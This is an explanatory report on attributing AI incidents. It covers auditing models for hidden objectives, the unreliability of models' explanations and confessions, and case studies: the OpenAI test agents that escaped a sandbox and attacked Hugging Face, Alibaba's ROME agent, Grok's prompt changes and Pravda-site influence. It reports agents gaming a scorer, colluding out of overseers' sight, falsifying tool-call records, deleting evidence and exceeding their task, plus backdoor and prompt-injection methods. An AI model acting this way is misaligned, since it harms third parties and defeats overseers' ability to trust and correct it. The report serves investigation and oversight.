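In 2025, Anthropic ran an exercise in which four teams tried to discover a hidden objective in a model. The model had learned to pursue high scores in training instead of doing what people wanted. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the teams found the objective. It also cites a different exercise in which black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests. The 2025 exercise had too few teams to measure how much an investigator loses by not having the weights.

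AuditBench is a larger comparison, covering 56 models. Sheshadri and colleagues gave each model one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as favouring Russia's geopolitical interests, and trained it not to admit the behaviour. An agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5 then investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. The agent made ten guesses after each investigation, and the researchers counted a success if any of them was right.

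| Tools | Needs the weights | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | No | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus many automatically generated passages for the model to continue | No | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus having the model write the user's messages | No | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus forcing the model to begin its reply with chosen words | No | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus altering activations to make the model more honest | Yes | 22.3% |

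The most effective tools did not need access to the model's weights. Tools that used the weights raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit, but lowered it by almost four percentage points on models trained more strongly not to confess.

Withholding the weights would therefore have made little difference to this investigating agent, largely because the models were unintelligible and it could make little use of the weights. In one case, a tool for examining the model's internals pointed to competitive programming, which was closely related to the hidden behaviour of faking solutions to coding tests, but the agent asked generic coding questions and missed the behaviour.

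The accounting firm would still be worse off than the best black-box investigator in the table. It might have only ordinary chat, because the vendor of a commercial assistant may not let customers force the start of a reply or have the model continue raw text. The agent in the benchmark also had no access to the training data, which might have helped more than the weights. And every model had a planted behaviour, so the results don't show how often the agent would report one in a clean model.

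### Asking the model why it acted

If the accounting firm asked its assistant why it sent the file, the assistant would predict a suitable answer from the question and whatever remained of the conversation. That text does not include the activations that produced the email. The model may repeat some of the same computation when it processes the conversation again, but its answer need not describe that computation. If the hostile email is no longer in the context, the model has even less information to answer from.

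A model's explanation of its answer can be convincing and still leave out the cause. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues altered inputs in ways that changed models' answers, and the models' stated reasoning did not mention the alterations (summarised in Raval, Shenoy and Vaidheeswaran, *Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents*, 2026).

Raval and colleagues tested how language models explain the actions of a separate, simulated agent to its operator. The agent adjusts electricity generation using German demand data. For ten steps, the researchers fed the agent readings that were 600 megawatts too high. They collected ten explanations each from GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini, and none of the 30 flagged a problem. In another test, the agent had changed generation in the wrong direction when a better option was available, and the models' explanations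 justified the action 80% to 95% of the time.

These results show that an operator could read a series of fluent explanations and not learn that someone had tampered with the input. They don't measure how often current models misreport their own reasons, because the models were old, they were explaining another system's actions, and their prompt discouraged them from checking the numbers. The false readings were all the same size and shifted the agent's estimate by less than 1% of the grid's capacity. A better prompt or a larger error might have produced some warnings.

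### Confessions and clean replies

An agent may also admit to a leak. *'I leaked secrets'* (Udinmwen, November 2026) describes a coding assistant that admitted leaking live passwords. During a routine code review, it could not find a configuration file and collected the computer's environment variables instead. Investigators can check such an admission against the logs and the exposed passwords. If the account is right, the agent leaked the passwords by mistake, and its admission is not evidence of an attack.

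Models can also confess to things they haven't done. When Sheshadri and colleagues altered models' activations to make them more honest, the models often admitted to bad behaviour they didn't have, which led the investigating agent to follow false leads. Suppose an assistant says "yes, I leaked the file" in 90% of cases when it did and 60% when it didn't. If the firm initially thought there was a 50% chance that the assistant had leaked the file, a confession should raise that estimate only to 60%.

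A normal reply is poor evidence that a system wasn't compromised, as the hidden attacks in Gray Swan's contest showed. Even an accurate explanation can leave out an attack. Suppose a hostile email in March planted a note in the office assistant's memory saying that the address belonged to the auditors. In May, the assistant might explain that it sent the file because the address belongs to the auditors. That would correctly report the note it relied on, but not who planted it.

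The attacker's text can also influence the explanation. Raval and colleagues placed instructions in the data that their explaining models read, and some of the attacks worked on all three models. An assistant's answer is therefore not independent evidence if the session still contains the suspected text. The record of tool calls is more reliable because ordinary software writes it. *SilentCall* (2026), a study of backdoored agents that make hidden tool calls, therefore uses a defence that monitors the agent as it runs and doesn't need its weights or training data.

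### Using a reasoning trace as a lead

Many models write out their reasoning before they act. This reasoning is usually more useful than an explanation requested afterwards, because it was in the model's context when the model chose the action and so could have influenced the choice. It may still omit the real cause, or give a reason that didn't affect the choice.

A reasoning trace can greatly reduce the number of documents an investigator has to test. In the experiments by Ahad and colleagues, one model's reasoning usually named the planted document. Testing only the document named in the trace takes 40 runs, compared with 3,640 to test all 91 documents in their store 40 times each.

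If the leak stops when the investigator removes that document, the removal test confirms the lead, whether or not the model described its reasoning faithfully. If the leak continues, the trace may have been wrong, or the same instruction may remain somewhere else. If the trace mentions no document, the investigator can't rule out the document store and still has to test the most likely documents.

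Investigators can check a model's claims about its own backdoor in a similar way. *From Poisoned to Aware* describes training that teaches a poisoned model to state its trigger. An investigator can then run the same harmless prompts with and without the stated trigger and compare the results. If the planted behaviour appears only with the trigger, those runs are the evidence of a backdoor.

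## Cases in which the cause was disputed or first misjudged

Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed on 16 July 2026 that an intruder had broken into part of its production systems. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributes the intrusion to an autonomous AI agent system and compares it to the "agentic attacker" that the industry had been predicting. Five days later, OpenAI announced that the agents were its own. They had left a test environment and broken into Hugging Face while trying to get a passing score.

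### How investigators traced the Hugging Face intrusion

Hugging Face was right that AI agents had carried out the attack, and it said it did not know which model they used. But it mentioned only two possibilities, a jailbroken commercial model or an open-weight model without restrictions, and both suggest an outsider who wanted the attack to happen. The attack actually came from an OpenAI test of how well two models could exploit software flaws, for which OpenAI had switched off some of their safeguards. An unreleased research model carried out most of the attack. The other model was GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use.

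A victim can more easily explain a breach by a new kind of attacker working at machine speed than one caused by an ordinary security lapse. Hugging Face's business also depends on open models, and the company used its disclosure to recommend keeping an open model ready for emergencies. These interests may have affected what it emphasised, but there is no sign that they led it to blame the wrong attacker.

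The recommendation came from Hugging Face's experience analysing a log of more than 17,000 of the intruder's actions. The company first tried commercial models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies the models as Claude Opus and Fable. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own computers and finished in hours what would usually take days. The filters failed because an attack command reads the same whether a criminal or an incident responder submits it, a problem that investigators also face.

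*A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face* reports that the reconstruction eventually covered about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. The actions came at machine speed from many short-lived sandboxes, which supported the conclusion that software was choosing them. They did not show who had started that software or what instructions it had.

The answer came from comparing two companies' records. OpenAI's technical report gives the sequence:

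| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flags suspicious activity in OpenAI's research network. Responders trace it to a test and advise that they need not stop the test. |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders find that agents have taken control of an internal software service. They take it offline, and testing resumes two days later. |
| 11–13 July | Agents compromise parts of Hugging Face's production systems. |
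| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the intrusion affected OpenAI's data. |
| 19 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to investigate the same kind of test. Nothing yet connects it to Hugging Face. |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored in an outside account, and contacts Hugging Face again. |

Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of those credentials during its own investigation. Willison (2026) points out in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI learned it was responsible by asking Hugging Face to cancel credentials that were already cancelled. Hugging Face then reported that it had found the name of OpenAI's internal server and the same outside storage account in its evidence.

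Matching credentials alone would not have settled the question, because the agents had found some Hugging Face users' credentials in public, where an unrelated thief could also have found them. The server name and the storage account were much more specific evidence. Someone trying to frame OpenAI could have left its server name at Hugging Face, but could not have created the matching records at OpenAI without breaking in there too. OpenAI's admission is also strong evidence, because it exposed the company to blame for an attack that nobody had publicly linked to it.

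OpenAI had made the opposite mistake to Hugging Face, which saw harmful behaviour and described an outside attacker. In June, OpenAI's responders correctly traced suspicious activity to one of the company's own tests, but they underrated the behaviour and let the test continue. OpenAI now accepts that, in hindsight, some of the early signals could have led to a faster response.

### Hostile behaviour without a hostile person

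The intruders collected credentials, moved from system to system and spread their work across public web services. Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face* adds that agents searched the company's internal chat, ignored a warning that the data was sensitive, tried to delete evidence and labelled stolen resources "LOOT". In a human intruder, this conduct would be good evidence of criminal intent.

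The agents' instructions contained no such plan. METR, which evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research reviewed about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that the instructions told each agent to break into an assigned practice target through one specified flaw and said that any other approach would fail. But the flaw could not be exploited in an estimated 30% to 40% of the targets. Agents with impossible tasks began looking for ways to fool the automated scorer, and about 1,200 of them shared ideas on an unauthorised message board. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

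Many agents recognised in their reasoning that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined because they expected the results to help the group and tended to help their peers. Other agents also sent them assignments, which they may have taken as instructions. Some of those messages were arguably indirect prompt injections, since they led agents to do things their operator had not asked for, although no human attacker wrote them.

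The logs at Hugging Face could hardly have shown whether the attack came from a criminal's agents or a developer's runaway test agents. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* argues that the operator's speed and autonomy were new, but its moves were not. If both kinds of agents make the same moves, seeing those moves does not make either explanation more likely. A hostile operator was still a reasonable first guess because, according to OpenAI, there was no earlier known case of a group of agents attacking without authorisation. That guess will become weaker if such cases become more common.

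The conclusion that Hugging Face's systems were compromised still holds. Whoever or whatever the intruders were, they entered against the company's wishes, and the company had to close the same holes and replace the same credentials. But the search for a culprit changes. Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to the police, who would normally look for someone who wanted it to happen.

Even after investigators knew the source, the first account of the motive was incomplete. OpenAI said in July that its models had tried to steal the test's solutions, according to SC Media UK's *Hugging Face ‘attacker’ revealed to be OpenAI agents that escaped testing sandbox*. METR found that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked. They had already worked out how to generate the passing answers, but believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject answers they had got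 by cheating. OpenAI had not set up that check, so the agents could have passed without attacking anyone. Nobody could have discovered this motive from the list of stolen files, because the false belief behind it appeared only in the agents' reasoning and messages.

Commentators also disagreed about whether the agents had "gone rogue". *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) quotes Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor at the University of Surrey, as saying that the agent did what it was asked to do and cheated. That is too generous, because METR reported a month later that the instructions had limited the agents to one flaw. Eric Brandwine, an engineer at Amazon, told SC Media UK that the incident was more about infrastructure and controls than about models going rogue. He is right that stronger controls would have stopped the agents, but that doesn't explain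 why they ignored their instructions. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* sensibly separates what the models did from what the surrounding system permitted.

### How far the agents' records can be trusted

METR's account of the agents' motives depends on transcripts that the agents were trying to falsify. At least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, contain tool calls in which an agent had substituted a different command for the one shown. The substitutions METR found were small tests. In every case METR saw, the agents' stated aim was to fool the scorer, not human investigators, and they showed no interest in altering the record of their reasoning. METR could not rule out larger falsifications that it had missed.

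Another weakness was that METR had so much material to review that it had to delegate much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. When one analysis agent described another agent submitting a malicious code change under a harmless-sounding description, it did not make clear that this was deceptive. METR found no case of its analysis agents lying but was not confident that it would have noticed one.

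OpenAI also chose the investigation's dates and could redact non-public information, and METR could not run the research model that did most of the work. METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 of free computing credits. It acknowledges that its wish not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators affected some drafting decisions, but it stands by its conclusions.

Outsiders later found evidence that neither company had published. The agents had left fragments of their code in links on a public link-shortening service, and the Swarm traces researchers decoded more than 80,000 pieces. Hugging Face confirmed that the pieces matched material from its own investigation, although it had not known about this list of links. The match is a useful check on the attack's technical history because it doesn't depend on transcripts that OpenAI selected, but it provides less evidence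 of why the agents attacked.

### Alibaba's ROME training run

A team training an agent model called ROME on Alibaba's cloud had reached the same kind of conclusion months earlier. *Let It Flow* (2025) reports that a firewall flagged a burst of security violations from the team's training servers. Some of the traffic looked like attempts to reach internal systems, and some like cryptocurrency mining. The team first treated this as a conventional incident, such as badly configured network controls or an outside intruder.

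The violations kept recurring without a clear pattern in time. The team compared the firewall's timestamps with its training records and found that the suspicious traffic consistently occurred while an agent was using tools and running code. The model's logs showed that the agent had started the relevant actions. In one case, it opened a remote-access connection to an outside address. *Let It Flow* concludes that the behaviour was a side effect of training, because the task prompts contained no instruction to do it and the tasks did not require it.

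This evidence makes it unlikely that an intruder bypassed the agent entirely. If someone had broken into the servers directly, the traffic would probably have continued between the agent's episodes, and the agent's logs would not have contained the actions that produced it. But the evidence doesn't exclude an attacker who acted through the agent. Many of the training tasks came from public code repositories, which strangers can edit, and hidden instructions in one of them could have produced the same timestamps and logs even if the task prompt was harmless. *Let It Flow* reports no test that reran the episodes without the outside material, and it publishes none of the episodes' transcripts.

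It is also unclear whether ROME itself mined the cryptocurrency. The account appears in a section about collecting training data, where several agents built on different models generated examples. But it attributes the behaviour to reinforcement learning, a different stage in which the model being trained learns from rewards.

The basic events are credible because the team had little to gain from admitting that its servers had attacked other systems. Blaming the agent was more useful to the team, since the same section then describes the safety data it built in response. The original suspicion of bad network controls may have been partly right, because better controls could have blocked the traffic whatever the agent did. The agent explanation is the best supported, but no outside investigator has publicly confirmed it.

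### xAI's explanations for Grok

In May 2025, Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, began making claims about "white genocide" in South Africa. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) reports that xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" of Grok's system instructions in the early hours of 14 May and said it had restored the earlier version. The company had given a similar explanation for an incident that February. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reports that xAI also said someone had circumvented its review process.

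A changed instruction is a plausible cause because it can alter a chatbot's answers to everyone at once and make it raise a subject that users have not mentioned. Grok said it had been instructed to accept the white genocide narrative as real and bring it into unrelated answers. *xAI blames unnamed unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations* warns that Grok is not a reliable source. Still, the instructions would have been in Grok's context, so its statement was at least a lead that xAI could check against the stored instructions.

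The evidence that the change was "unauthorized" is much weaker. xAI did not disclose who made it or how. It promised measures to stop employees from changing the instructions without review, which suggests that an insider with some legitimate access made the change. Whether this was a compromise depends on whether anyone with authority had approved it, and xAI has an obvious interest in saying that nobody had. A record showing who made the change, when, and that nobody had approved it would settle most of the question.

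The explanation in July took longer to emerge. On 8 July, Fortune (2025) reported users' complaints that Grok's answers had moved to the political right. Lucas Hansen, a cofounder of the nonprofit CivAI, attributed the shift to a change that xAI had just made to the system instructions. That day Grok also posted antisemitic messages, and xAI suspended its replies. Musk put at least part of the blame on users when he wrote on 9 July that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and too easy to manipulate, as PolitiFact reports.

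xAI later gave a different account. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports that, according to the company, a code update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July had brought back old instructions that changed how Grok interpreted users' posts. The update was live for 16 hours, until about 3 p.m. the next day. That fits PolitiFact's account, in which Grok was calling its earlier posts an "unacceptable error" at around the same hour, 6 p.m. Eastern time.

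The two explanations can both be true, since the old instructions might have made Grok more likely to copy the tone of users' posts. But they differ on who was at fault and what needed fixing. Manipulation by users would be something like a jailbreak, while an xAI update that made Grok follow hostile posts would be closer to a misconfiguration. The update can't explain any answers Grok gave before the update went live, so Hansen's explanation could still be right for some of the earlier shift.

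On 15 July, xAI described a separate problem with the newer Grok 4. According to the company's statement, quoted by Willison (2025), when users asked the model for its surname, it searched the web and found a viral meme in which Grok had called itself "MechaHitler". Coverage of the first failure therefore caused a second one without an attack or a change to the model's instructions.

xAI published its new system instructions after each incident, which lets outsiders see what the company says Grok is now running. It doesn't let them repeat the failures, because xAI has removed the code it blamed. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes deeply for Grok's horrific behavior* calls the July explanation a "flimsy excuse" and notes how little xAI discloses about Grok's training data. The statements remain the company's own account of a failure that only it could investigate.

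In March 2016, Microsoft withdrew its Twitter chatbot Tay within a day of launch after it posted racist messages. Microsoft blamed a coordinated attack by some users, but also admitted a "critical oversight" in failing to prepare for one. The users were hostile, but Tay's design also let them choose its words, for example by telling it to repeat what they wrote.

### Russian websites and chatbots' answers

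A chatbot can also repeat propaganda that it finds on the web, and researchers disagree about whether anyone causes this deliberately. In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims spread by a network of pro-Kremlin websites called Pravda. The chatbots repeated the claims in about a third of their answers. Because the network publishes millions of articles but attracts few human readers, NewsGuard concluded that it was meant to influence AI models. The American Sunlight Project, a nonprofit that studies disinformation, calls this practice "LLM grooming".

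Maxim Alyukov, Mykola Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) disputed this in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* They questioned four chatbots and found that only 5% of the answers repeated disinformation and 8% referred to Pravda sites, often to warn that a claim was false or unverified. The references were concentrated in narrow subjects that reputable outlets had barely covered. On this view, the chatbots cited Pravda because they found little else on those subjects, a shortage that researchers call a data void.

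The two percentages measure different things. NewsGuard started with claims the network was known to spread, and sometimes worded its questions as if the claims were true or asked for help promoting them. This method shows what can happen when a user asks about the subjects the network focuses on, but it overstates how often an ordinary user would see the network's claims. The smaller study covered fewer chatbots and subjects, so its low rate may not hold elsewhere. Both organisations' incentives deserve attention, but NewsGuard's are clearer because it sells AI companies data for avoiding unreliable sources.

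A data void and deliberate influence can both be present, because someone who wanted to influence chatbots would have good reason to write about subjects that nobody else covers. John Mark Dougan, an American in Moscow known for a different set of pro-Kremlin sites, said publicly in January 2025 that spreading Russian narratives could change AI worldwide. His statement shows that at least one propagandist had this aim, but not that the operators of Pravda did.

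Even without knowing the operators' aim, researchers could test what caused the false claims by repeating the same questions, first with Pravda sites removed from the search results and then with web search turned off. If the claims disappeared in the first test, the pages retrieved during the conversation were responsible. If they persisted with search off, the model had probably learned them in training, perhaps from other sites. The dispute is largely about the missing evidence that the operators meant to influence chatbots, such as internal plans, payments tied to chatbot citations, or pages designed for crawlers.

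### When prompting is called hacking

In other disputes, both sides agree that someone typed prompts but disagree about whether that was hacking. The New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement in December 2023 and attached examples of ChatGPT reproducing its articles. OpenAI replied in February 2024 that the newspaper had paid someone to "hack" OpenAI's products, using deceptive prompts and tens of thousands of attempts to get those results. The newspaper's lawyer said the Times had simply used the product to look for evidence of copying.

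Describing the results as the product of an attack helped OpenAI, because it made them poor evidence of what ordinary users would see and made the company partly a victim, while describing them as normal use supported the newspaper's copyright claim. A result that appears once in 10,000 tries is weak evidence of what happens in ordinary use, but it still shows that the model could produce the text. OpenAI made the hacking accusation as part of its defence and did not sue over it, so the judge did not need to rule on whether the newspaper had hacked anything when he let the main copyright claims go ahead in April 2025.

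US law defines hacking more narrowly than everyday speech does. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that the main federal hacking law covers people who obtain information from parts of a computer that are off limits to them, but not people who misuse information they were entitled to obtain. On that reading, breaking a chatbot's terms of use doesn't by itself make a customer a hacker.

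Extracting a system prompt is a harder case, because the operator wants to hide the prompt from users but has included it in the text the model uses to produce every answer. OpenEvidence, which runs a chatbot for doctors, sued a competitor, Pathway Medical, in February 2025. It alleged that someone at Pathway had gained access with a doctor's identification number and then used prompt injection to extract the chatbot's hidden instructions. In June it made similar allegations against Doximity. The false identity would be a more conventional basis for a claim of unauthorised access than the wording of the prompts. However, the complaints give only one side's account and don't prove that the prompts worked or that using them was unlawful.

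The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic involved no alleged intrusion. In September 2026, a US appeals court voted 2–1 to uphold the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk. According to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the majority accepted the government's argument that the company's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. The court did not find that Anthropic had tampered with a model or planned to, so the ruling is not evidence that a system was compromised. A federal court in California had found a parallel designation under another law to be unconstitutional retaliation. In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

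### Evidence of intention

Most records that can show intention are about people, and investigators will often find them outside the model. They include the instructions someone gave, earlier drafts, the account that entered them, any approval, and messages about the expected result. A person's response to a warning can also be evidence of intention. Someone who leaves a harmful instruction in place after learning what it does is harder to excuse than someone who wrote it carelessly and then removed it.

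Each disputed case lacks a different part of this record. For Grok in May 2025, the public knows the time and the alleged cause but not who was responsible. For ROME, it has a description of the agent's actions but not the full text the agent had read. For the Pravda network, it has the published pages but not the plans behind them. The Hugging Face case is better documented because METR could examine the original instructions and the agents' messages and reasoning, so investigators can say with some confidence that the agents pursued the attack without a person directing it.

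The agents wrote in their reasoning traces that the attack was out of scope and then joined it. This is evidence that the information was available to them when they acted, but it is not a confession in the legal sense. Whether a model can intend harm as a person does is a separate question, and whatever the answer, it would still be necessary to ask what its developer knew. OpenAI's staff did not order the attack, but they had chosen the test and its safeguards, and had already seen agents take control of an internal service.

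Companies have reasons to prefer some explanations over others. Blaming an attacker makes the company look like a victim and may draw attention away from its weak security. Blaming an unnamed employee keeps the fault away from management. Blaming the AI can make a decision about its permissions look like an unforeseeable event, and saying that an agent escaped also makes it look capable.

These incentives can shape even a factually accurate explanation. OpenAI's report calls the Hugging Face attack an "outlier scenario" produced by a rare combination of events. An attack on another company may have been unusual, but the behaviour that led to it was not. The same report describes agents trying to get around their network restrictions in May and taking over an internal service in June. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that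 METR has recorded 44 cases of misbehaviour by large developers' agents, including escapes from testing, fabricated results and actions that users did not want.

METR wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, and to be able to run the models and analyse their training data. Such access would help most where the only account of a failure comes from the company responsible, as it did with xAI, but it would not recover records that nobody kept. If an accounting firm's AI assistant sends out a file it shouldn't have, the firm's administrator may say that the assistant "went rogue", while the software vendor says that a hacker must have got in. An outside investigator can decide between these explanations only if the firm kept the assistant's instructions, a record of who changed them, and the full text the assistant read before it sent the file.
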